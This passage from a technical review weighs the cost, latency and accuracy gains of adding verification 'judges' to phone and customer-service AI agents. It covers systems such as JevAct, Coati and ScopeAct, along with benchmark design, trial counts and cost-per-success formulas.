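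Running a judge less often saves all the calls and time that each skipped check would have used. MobileUse skips its judge when the agent is confident, ScopeAct's large model reviews the work only after a plan is finished, and VeriSafe Agent writes its rules once per task. Coati decides when to check based on what the action would do. Before a tap on a button such as *Submit order*, it makes one model call to check whether the screen shows every value the task requires.

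Such buttons are rare, so this adds about one call per task. At the 4 seconds per verdict assumed earlier, the check takes 4 seconds per task, compared with 52 seconds for judging 13 actions. A wrong submission takes several actions to undo, if it can be undone. Assuming three actions of 17 seconds each, the check saves time overall if it prevents a wrong submission in at least about one task in 13.

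The only evidence that it does so is one documented case, the order for two copies instead of three. Ying and colleagues didn't compare the agent with and without this check. The method also relies on labels, so it could miss a send button that shows only an icon if the app gives the icon no readable name.

*Think Before You Act* (October 2026) tests the same idea more thoroughly, in customer service. It describes JevAct, which checks an agent before it changes data, for example by booking or canceling a flight, but not when it looks up information. The agent works through typed commands instead of a screen.

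JevAct prepares its checks in advance from the airline's written policy. A large model turns the policy into code for facts that can be determined from the records, yes-or-no questions for facts that depend on the conversation, and a rule that combines the answers. For a cancellation, the code can calculate how many hours have passed since the booking, and one question asks whether the customer explicitly confirmed the cancellation. The policy allows a cancellation for any of several reasons, such as a booking made in the last 24 hours or a business-class ticket, so the rule requires only one of these reasons to apply.

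The questions go to Kev, an open-source decision model similar to Jev. JevAct treats an answer as "no" only if Kev gives "yes" a probability of 5% or less. If JevAct finds a violation, the agent gets the reason and up to two chances to revise its command. After that, the next command goes through without a check.

A single trial on 50 airline tasks, with GPT-4.1 as the agent, separated the parts:

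| Version | Success | Commands sent back per task |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 50% | none |
| Code and Kev | 72% | 0.38 |
| Code only | 68% | 0.28 |
| Kev only | 57% | 0.29 |
| Code and a smaller Kev | 58% | 0.22 |
| Every change sent back once, without a check | 50% | 1.00 |

The code accounts for most of the gain. The difference between 68% and 72% is two tasks, which is too few to show that Kev adds anything. The trial's result was also lucky, since the full version averaged 65% over three runs in the study's main comparison, up from 52% without checks.

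The last row matters because a rejection gives the agent a second attempt, which might help by itself. It didn't help GPT-4.1. But when gpt-oss-120b was the agent, rejecting every change raised the share of tasks completed in all three runs from 32% to 42%, as much as the full set of checks did, so the verdicts themselves may have added nothing for that agent. Across six agents, the full set of checks raised this share for four and lowered it for two.

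The code also needs careful preparation. Its first version rejected 11.3% of correct changes on tasks held back for testing. A large model then reviewed commands the code had flagged and fixed the bugs it found, such as one that made the code treat an error message as a customer record. This cut the false-alarm rate to 1.4%. By the earlier calculation, the first version would have hurt an agent that is 99% accurate, and the repaired version would be close to the break-even rate if it caught 70% of errors.

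A phone agent can't adopt this method directly, because the airline agent's commands have names and its records have labeled fields. On a phone, a program has to work out which tap changes data and read the relevant values from the screen. It can read some of those values in apps with a good accessibility tree, but VeriSafe Agent needed screens labeled by hand to get the rest.

### What the judge costs and what its verdicts cost

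*Think Before You Act* also tested different models as the judge on the airline tasks, with the code unchanged. The success rates are averages over three runs with GPT-4.1 as the agent, which completed about 53% of the tasks without checks:

| Judge | Type | Success | Judge's cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kev, 0.8 billion parameters | Decision model | 66% | $0.0003 |
| Kev, 9 billion | Decision model | 63% | $0.0008 |
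| Kev, 27 billion | Decision model | 70% or 72% | $0.0017 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Writes its answer | 68% | $0.0027 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Writes its answer | 72% | $0.0040 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Commercial, writes its answer | 72% | $0.0156 |
| GPT-4.1 | Commercial, writes its answer | 67% | $0.0231 |

The study gives both figures for the largest Kev. It used only 50 tasks, so differences of a few points between judges mean little, but the judges' costs differ by a factor of up to 77. Even the most expensive judge cost about 2 cents per task, because it ran only when the agent was about to change something.

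One-word answers save less than the table may suggest. The 27-billion-parameter Kev is a retrained version of Qwen3.8-27B, so the two are the same size and differ mainly in that Kev answers in one word and Qwen writes more. Kev took 2.7 seconds per request on a data-center graphics card and Qwen took 4.0, so leaving out the writing saved about a third of the time. This fits the earlier finding that most of the time in a judging call goes to processing the prompt. The larger cost gap between Kev and the commercial judges comes from comparing estimated hardware costs with a provider's prices. The estimate assumes a rented card at $2 an hour that is always busy, and a single user's phone agent would not keep it that busy.

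Checking also changes how much work the agent does, and this can cost more than the judge. On the airline tasks, GPT-4.1 read about 1,700 more tokens per task with the checks on. At $2 per million tokens, the extra reading cost 0.3 cents per task, twice the cost of the largest Kev.

The effect was much greater on telecom support tasks, where JevAct also checks whether the agent is giving up too early. GPT-4.1 read 167,000 tokens per task instead of 131,000, which adds about 7 cents per task if the provider caches nothing. The share of tasks it completed at least once in three runs also rose, from 46% to 83%. But in a further test with a different model playing the customer, the gain on telecom tasks disappeared.

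### How small can a judge be?

A second test in the same study suggests that a large judge has a bigger advantage over a tiny one than the table seems to show. The researchers took 260 proposed changes to airline data, of which 101 were wrong, and had each version of Kev judge them without help from the code. The largest version caught 32 of the errors and rejected only 2 of the 159 correct changes. If 70% of second attempts succeed, the break-even condition implies that such a judge helps any agent that is less than about 98% accurate on these changes.

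At the same threshold, the 9-billion-parameter version caught 10 errors and the smallest caught none, so the smallest judge's 66% success rate in the table was probably due to the code. The smaller versions did worst on long inputs, which were longer than their developer had tested. On short inputs, they did poorly partly because the researchers had set the threshold for the largest version. With its own threshold, the middle version caught 16 of the 69 errors instead of 8, still without a false alarm. A smaller replacement judge will therefore probably need a new threshold.

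Even with the largest judge, the prepared questions could not catch 42 of the 101 wrong changes, because the questions covered the airline's policy and not what the customer had asked for. A better model would not catch those errors without better questions.

Using cheaper models for checks has had mixed results in Minitap, a phone agent. One of its models reviews each subgoal that the backbone model reports as complete, then decides whether to continue or plan again. When Favreau and colleagues gave this role to an 8-billion-parameter model and kept Gemini 2.5 Pro everywhere else, success fell from 100% to between 50% and 58%. In another configuration, a cheap model with about 120 billion parameters had the role, and the agent still completed every task. That configuration used a frontier model only as the backbone and cost $1.07 per task instead of $1.58. The reviewing model also directs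 the rest of the agent, so poor judging may not be the only reason success fell with the small model.

Zhang's experiments suggest that small models are poor at reporting when they are stuck. Zhang replaced ScopeAct's fast model, which also has to make these reports, with Qwen3.5-9B, an open model that anyone can run on their own hardware. Qwen reported that it was stuck 0.02 times per task, compared with 0.85 for the original model. Success fell from 96.3% to 89.9% with up to 100 actions and from 81.0% to 57.8% under the official step budget. On tasks that both versions solved, Qwen took 18.6 actions instead of 12.7. Using Qwen saved API charges, but its replies took 111 seconds per task instead of about 15.

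EcoAgent moves more of the work out of the cloud. A large model plans, a 7-billion-parameter model operates the phone, and a 2-billion-parameter model observes the results. In Zhang's comparison, EcoAgent made 0.6 large-model calls per action, while M3A made 2.1, but EcoAgent was the slowest of the eleven agents and completed the fewest tasks. Its success rate under the official budget was 18.1%. The small models ran on a data-center graphics card, so slow phone hardware doesn't explain the delay. The model operating the phone was small too, so the test doesn't show how much of the failure was due to the observer.

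Dai and colleagues estimate that a recent phone chip could score all of V-Droid's possible actions for one step in 2.5 seconds. They calculated this from the chip's published speed and did not run the model on a phone. The model needed about 16 gigabytes of memory on their graphics cards, which is more than many phones have.

### When faster decisions make a worse agent

A fast model's mistakes can add more time than its speed saves. *General Decision Models* (2026) measured this on customer-service tasks for an online store. Jev chose the agent's actions, while the original language model still filled in the details and wrote the replies. The median task time fell from 257 seconds to 147, but the success rate also fell, from 86.1% to 73.9%, and the slowest 5% of runs took more than 702 seconds, up from 662. A wrong choice early in a task left the agent with extra work in every later turn.

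Zhang cites another 2026 study, *When faster decisions do not make better agents*, which found that faster decisions can come with lower success and failed recovery. In an extreme case from ScopeAct, the fast model received the whole task, with no large model to plan or review, and completed only 16.7% of AndroidWorld's tasks, at 0.3 cents each.

These tests concern choosing actions, but the reason for the failures also applies to judging. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) sorted 1,131 decisions by how much a reasoning model had to write before it could answer. Jev was right 99% of the time when the reasoning took fewer than 250 tokens, but 50% when it took more than 4,000. It could tell what a single record contained, but not reliably what several records implied together or whether the information it had been given was correct.

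A phone agent can reasonably use a decision model to check whether a switch is now on or a field contains the right date, but the model is a poor choice for a completion check that requires comparing an order with a message in another app. Similarly, JevAct uses code for the arithmetic and asks Kev one narrow question at a time.

Running such a judge several times and taking a vote may add little accuracy. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) tried this on difficult multiple-choice questions, changing the order of the answers each time. A vote over eight attempts raised Jev's accuracy by only about one point. Jev gave the same answer all eight times on nearly 60% of the questions, and more than a third of those unanimous answers were wrong. On a separate set of four-option questions, reordering the options made two versions of Jev miss 16% and 22% of the questions they had first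 answered correctly. V-Droid isn't affected by the order of the options because it asks about each action separately.

A design can instead use the fast judge's confidence to decide when to call a slower one, as Coati does when it hands uncertain steps to its backbone model. This works for some errors. In *What Can't Jev Decide?*, a wrong answer had lower confidence than a right one in 83% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. But when the error came from outdated information, the figure was 53%. A fast judge that receives an old screenshot is therefore likely to be as confident as usual, so its confidence would not trigger a call to the slower judge. The program has to check that the screenshot is current before it sends the request.

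## How should the success gained be weighed against time and money?

The most useful measure is the money and time spent for each extra task the agent completes because of the judge. For each extra success, ScopeAct's final review costs about 20 cents and takes about 105 seconds. If a judge that checks every action adds 52 seconds and 6 to 16 cents to each task and raises success by two percentage points, each extra success costs $3 to $8 and requires about 43 minutes of waiting. These figures are of little use unless the test behind them is fair, and few published tests are large enough to measure a two-point gain.

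### A fair test of a judge

A fair test compares two versions of an agent that differ only in the judge. They use the same backbone model, attempt the same tasks and have the same limits on actions and time.

A judge's accuracy depends on which backbone model's mistakes it has to catch. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that stronger models more often produce wrong outputs that pass a fixed check, and recommends remeasuring a judge's error rates whenever the model it checks changes. A gain measured with an older backbone model may therefore not carry over to a newer one.

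The test tasks should include ones the agent already completes without a judge. The VeriSafe study reran only the 15 tasks that its agent had failed, which shows how many failures each judge fixed but not how many successful runs it would have caused to fail. Some failed tasks also succeed on a second try without any judge.

Averages of cost and time should include failed runs. If a judge keeps sending the agent back on a hard task until the run reaches its limit and fails, an average over only successful runs would leave out those wasted calls.

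Timing also needs care because a provider's servers are faster at some hours than at others. When Ying and colleagues timed two versions of Coati on everyday tasks, they alternated between the versions in every round so that server load would affect both equally. In their AndroidWorld trials, they reran tasks for every agent when the emulator had failed before the agent acted.

It also helps to record how often the judge intervenes. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, tested a method in which a model checks its own answer to a math problem and tries again if it finds a mistake. The method's score with the smallest model looked good for the computation used, but only because the model marked all its answers correct and never tried again.

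### What SPA-Bench measures

SPA-Bench, the 2025 test by Chen and colleagues, goes beyond the success rate and records seven measures for each run:

| Measure | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Success | Whether the agent completed the task |
| Step ratio | The agent's actions divided by a person's, for successful runs only |
| Reason for stopping | The agent claimed completion, reached the step limit or hit an error |
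| Premature stop | The agent claimed completion of an unfinished task |
| Overdue stop | The agent reached the limit although the task was finished |
| Time | Seconds taken |
| API cost | Dollars charged by the model's provider |

A stricter completion check prevents false claims of completion, but it also makes an agent continue after more tasks that are already done. Two agents tested on 150 English tasks in single apps illustrate these errors. M3A's claims of completion were false 24% of the time, but it never continued to the limit after finishing a task. Only 10% of SeeAct's claims were false, but it claimed completion on just a fifth of the tasks. In 28% of its runs that reached the limit, SeeAct had already completed the task, and these runs make up more than half of its successes. Both agents ran on GPT-4o, which is now old, but the trade-off applies to any completion check.

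The step ratio can mislead in a test of a judge. If the judge helps the agent complete difficult tasks that take many extra actions, those tasks enter the average and make the ratio worse, even though the agent has improved. Comparing the number of actions only on tasks the agent completes both with and without the judge avoids this problem.

Like AndroidWorld, SPA-Bench does not measure damage. *MobileGym* (2026), a simulated phone for testing agents, also counts runs that change something the task did not require.

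### How the step budget changes the result

Zhang scored the same AndroidWorld runs in two ways. The first allowed up to 100 actions and used the more lenient, corrected scoring program. The second used the official program and cut off each run at the official limit, which is 12 actions for the median task. The seven most successful agents finished in a different order:

| Agent | Up to 100 actions | Official limit and scoring | Change in rank |
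|---|---|---|---|
| ScopeAct | 96.3% | 81.0% | 1st to 1st |
| Minitap | 92.8% | 77.6% | 2nd to 3rd |
| MobileWorld PE | 91.4% | 62.9% | 3rd to 7th |
| M3A | 88.8% | 79.3% | 4th to 2nd |
| SeeAct-V | 87.9% | 75.0% | 5th to 4th |
| T3A | 85.3% | 72.1% | 6th to 5th |
| MobileUse | 83.6% | 70.1% | 7th to 6th |

The step limit explains most of MobileWorld PE's fall. The corrected scoring changed at most 12 of any agent's 348 results, or 3.4 points, while MobileWorld PE lost 28.5 points. MobileWorld PE also took more actions per task than any other agent in the table except MobileUse. The agents weren't told about the tighter limit during these runs, so some might have done better if they had planned for it.

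The action limit can also determine whether an improvement looks worthwhile. When Zhang replaced ScopeAct's small action-picking model with GPT-6.1 Sol, success rose by half a point with up to 100 actions, but by 3.8 points under the official limit. A judge that prevents wasted actions would probably also help more under the official limit, while one that causes extra actions would look worse there because fewer actions are allowed.

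Results from different tests are even harder to compare. Ying and colleagues tested three rival agents under the official limit and without direct access to the apps' databases. The agents completed between 59% and 78% of the tasks, well below the rates their developers reported from their own tests.

Tests also differ in what they count as a step and when they end a run. *From Interaction to Capability* (2026) allows 50 decisions per task on MobileWorld. Waiting counts as a decision, but an internal memory call doesn't, although its tokens count toward the cost. The test also checks the phone after every action and ends the run as soon as the task is complete. That rule would make a completion judge look more accurate than it is, because the run ends before the judge can wrongly reject a finished task. The judge could still catch false claims of completion, so the results would reflect most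 of the judge's benefits and few of its false alarms.

### How many trials are enough?

Coati's success rates in three AndroidWorld trials with its checks on were 89.7%, 87.1% and 82.8%, although the tasks and their details were the same each time. Comparing the first trial with the single trial without checks suggests that the checks made no difference to success, while comparing the third suggests that they lowered it by seven percentage points.

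Coding agents' results also vary between runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran twelve combinations of model, settings and agent program ten times each on 500 programming tasks. The best and worst runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Always choosing the model's most probable next token didn't remove the variation, because small differences in the computation can still change a word. In one pair of runs, the first 93 tokens were identical before the wording diverged. One run then searched a single file and failed, while the other searched the whole folder and succeeded.

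The number of trials needed for each version depends on this variation and on the size of the gain:

$$n \approx \frac{2\sigma^2(1.96+0.84)^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between trials and $\delta$ is the gain to detect, both in points. The two constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real gain at the usual 5% significance level. The middle column below is from Bjarnason and colleagues, and the last column applies the formula to Coati's standard deviation of 3.5 points.

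| Gain to detect | Trials per version, typical coding agent ($\sigma$ = 1.5) | Trials per version, Coati ($\sigma$ = 3.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 9 | 49 |
| 5 points | 2 | 8 |
| 10 points | 1 | 2 |

Coati's standard deviation is a rough estimate because it comes from only three trials. Still, most of the gains reported for phone judges are between two and ten points, and many come from a single trial.

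Comparing the two versions task by task gives a more precise estimate from the same runs, because it removes the differences in difficulty between tasks. In Mirzaei's study of math problems, ignoring the pairing would have widened the margins of error by about 40%. Zhang's paired result for the final review is convincing because nearly every task that only one version completed was completed by the version with the review.

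An average success rate can also hide inconsistency. Coati's average was 86.5%, but it completed only 81.9% of the tasks in all three trials. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend reporting both the share of tasks an agent completes at least once and the share it completes every time. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), another study of coding agents, does so. The share completed every time matters more to someone who wants the phone to do the same thing every morning.

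### Cost per solved task and cost per extra solved task

*Cost-of-Pass* (2025) defines the cost of a correct result as the average cost of an attempt, $C$, divided by the probability of success, $S$:

$$\text{cost per solved task} = \frac{C}{S}$$

An agent that succeeds half the time needs two attempts per success on average, so each success costs twice as much as an attempt. ScopeAct costs 10.8 cents per success with the final review and 8.1 cents without it. The time per success is almost the same, at 102 seconds with the review and 101 seconds without it.

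By this measure, the review doesn't seem worth the time and money, but the formula assumes that attempts are independent, that somebody notices every failure, and that a failed attempt does no harm. On a phone, the user may not discover for days that a task reported as done was never completed, and repeating it may create a second calendar entry or send a second message.

For the decision whether to add a judge, it is more useful to divide the added cost by the added success:

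$$\text{cost per extra solved task} = \frac{C_{\text{with}} - C_{\text{without}}}{S_{\text{with}} - S_{\text{without}}}$$

ScopeAct's review added 4.4 cents and 23 seconds per task and raised success by 21.9 points:

$$\frac{\$0.044}{0.219} \approx \$0.20 \qquad\qquad \frac{23\ \text{s}}{0.219} \approx 105\ \text{s}$$

Over 100 tasks, the user pays an extra $4.40 and waits an extra 38 minutes for about 22 more completed tasks. The variation between Zhang's three sets of tasks suggests a true gain of roughly 17 to 27 percentage points, or 16 to 26 cents per extra success. The review also continues the planning, so this price covers both checking and replanning.

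The cost per extra success is unreliable when the gain is small. If a judge adds 5 cents per task and its measured gain is two percentage points, plus or minus three, an extra success might cost $1, or the judge might be making the agent worse. When the gain is negative, as it was when GPT-5.2 judged the Seed-2.0-Pro agent, the figure has no useful meaning because the user pays more for fewer completed tasks.

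### Deciding whether to add a check

A cost per extra success is worth paying only if the success is worth more to the user. Chen and colleagues note that people are unlikely to wait a long time or pay several dollars for something they could do themselves in a few steps. A check may also prevent harm, which the success rate doesn't measure. The check is worth adding if

$$V\,\Delta s + L\,\Delta h > \Delta c + w\,\Delta t$$

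On the left, $\Delta s$ is the increase in the probability of success and $V$ is the value of a completed task. $\Delta h$ is the reduction in the probability of harm, and $L$ is the loss if it occurs. On the right, $\Delta c$ is the added charge, $\Delta t$ is the added time and $w$ is the loss to the user from each second of waiting. False alarms reduce $\Delta s$ or increase $\Delta t$.

For a user who values time at $18 an hour, or half a cent per second, a single check that costs 1.2 cents and takes 4 seconds costs 3.2 cents in all if the user watches the phone, because the wait adds 2 cents.

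Suppose first that the task is to turn on the dark theme. Doing it by hand would take about 20 seconds, so a success is worth around 10 cents. The agent fails 4% of the time and the check repairs half of those failures, so the check adds 0.2 cents of value per task, far less than it costs. A wrong theme also does almost no harm. The check would pay only if a success were worth at least $1.60. An ordinary program that reads the switch can do the same job for almost nothing.

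Now suppose the task is to send someone $50, and the user can't recover a payment to the wrong person. The check runs once, just before the tap that transfers the money, and stops three quarters of wrong payments, about the share of violations that MobileGrail stopped. It also rejects 5% of correct payments, and the user spends 20 seconds confirming each one. These false alarms add an average of half a cent per payment, which brings the cost of the check to 3.7 cents. The check saves an average of $37.50 for every wrong payment the agent would have made, so it pays for itself if the agent would send more than about one payment in 1,000 to the wrong person. For a $5 payment, the break-even rate is about one in 100.

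The inequality also shows how much a completed task must be worth to justify ScopeAct's review. For a user who watches the phone throughout, 23 seconds cost 11.5 cents, so the task must be worth more than about 73 cents. For a user who does something else in the meantime, the threshold is 20 cents. Both figures leave out the harm of a false completion. If the user relies on a reminder that the agent never set, the loss can be much larger than the value of setting it.

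### Other uses of the same money

A judge that passes this test may still not be the best use of the money, which could instead pay for a stronger model, more actions or a second attempt. Zhang's results allow a rough comparison of the final review with a stronger model and with more actions. The rows for more actions compare each agent's results under the official limit with its results when it could take up to 100 actions.

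| Change | Agent | Gain in points | Added API cost per task | Cost per extra success | Time per extra success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final review | ScopeAct | 21.9 | $0.044 | $0.20 | 105 s |
| More actions | ScopeAct | 15.3 | $0.019 | $0.12 | 72 s |
| More actions | MobileWorld PE | 28.5 | $0.079 | $0.28 | 102 s |
| More actions | M3A | 9.5 | $0.094 | $0.99 | 337 s |
| More actions | MobileUse | 13.5 | $0.459 | $3.40 | 27 min |
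| Stronger model to pick actions | ScopeAct | 0.5 | $0.335 | about $60 | over 2 hours |

Letting the agent continue past the official limit was the cheapest improvement for ScopeAct, because it adds cost only on tasks that would otherwise be cut off. Part of the gain in these rows comes from the more lenient scoring, and excluding that part raises ScopeAct's figure from 12 to 14 cents. For MobileUse, the extra actions were poor value because many went into runs that failed anyway.

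The stronger model completed only two more of the 348 tasks, so its true benefit could be zero. It gained 3.8 points under the official limit, where an extra success cost at most about $9. This result is weak evidence about upgrading other agents, because the stronger model already produced ScopeAct's plans and rescues.

A second attempt usually takes more time and money than a check because the agent has to repeat the whole task. It also requires a way to tell whether the first attempt failed. *Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling* (2026) tested repeated attempts using stored runs of 113 AndroidWorld tasks. A judge reviewed each task's runs one at a time and stopped at the first it considered successful. With up to seven runs per task, this raised the success rate to 64.6%, 11.9 points higher than choosing a run at random. A perfect judge would have reached 69.9%.

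The judging itself used little compute (three calls and about 19,000 tokens per run in a separate test with a smaller model), but the repeated runs used far more. About 30% of the tasks had no successful run among the seven. If the judge wrongly accepts 11% of failed runs, its overall rate in this test, the agent makes about five attempts on each of these tasks. Even if every other task needs only one attempt, the average is 2.2 runs per task, or about ten extra runs per extra success. Those ten runs would cost about $1 at ScopeAct's cost per run and more than $6 at M3A's.

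The return is even lower for an agent that already succeeds most of the time. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026), an agent attempted each task in a test of typed computer commands five times, and a judge picked the best attempt. Success rose from 83.1% to 86.5%. A judge that always picked a successful attempt when there was one would have reached 92.1%. The four extra runs per task added 3.4 points, so each extra success took almost 120 extra runs.

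These tests also start every attempt from a clean state. A real phone keeps the effects of the first attempt, so a second attempt may order the same meal again. A check during the task avoids much of this problem because it can stop a mistake before the agent has to start over.

### The missing equal-cost comparison

The comparisons above don't show whether the money spent on a judge would add more success if spent on something else, because each change added a different cost. An equal-cost test would measure what the judge costs, give the version without a judge the same amount to spend on something else, and compare their success. There appears to be no such published test for phone agents.

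Research on programming agents shows why success should be weighed against cost. In 2024, *AI Agents That Matter* found that simple strategies, such as trying again or moving to a stronger model after a failure, matched elaborate agents on a standard programming test. Some of those agents cost over 50% more than one of the simple strategies, and one cost more than 50 times as much. Researchers proposing new agents had credited planning and reflection for gains without testing such simple alternatives.

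Mirzaei's study is a good example of how to compare methods at equal token use. It collected 16 independent answers to each math question and calculated how accurate the most common answer would be for different numbers of attempts, which gives a curve of accuracy against tokens. Mirzaei then compared each method with the point on the curve that used the same number of tokens. None of the seven methods was reliably better than asking again and taking the most common answer. Having a model check its own work was worse in all 18 comparisons, and reliably worse in ten.

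A separate critic can improve accuracy more than voting does. *Process Supervision via Verbal Critique Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a model that receives written criticism with a vote over five answers, using a similar number of tokens for each. The criticized model was more accurate by 5.0 points on difficult science questions and 8.3 points on programming problems.

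Neither result applies directly to phones. Mirzaei's models had only their own text to inspect, whereas a judge that checks after an action also sees a new screen. An agent also can't make a payment five times and keep the most common result, because each payment takes effect.

Methods that use the same amount of computation can take different amounts of time. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025) compares generating extra answers with using a judge at equal computation, and leaves the comparison at equal waiting time to later work. On a phone, the two comparisons can favor different methods, because several proposals for the next action can be generated in parallel, while a judge has to wait until there is something to check.
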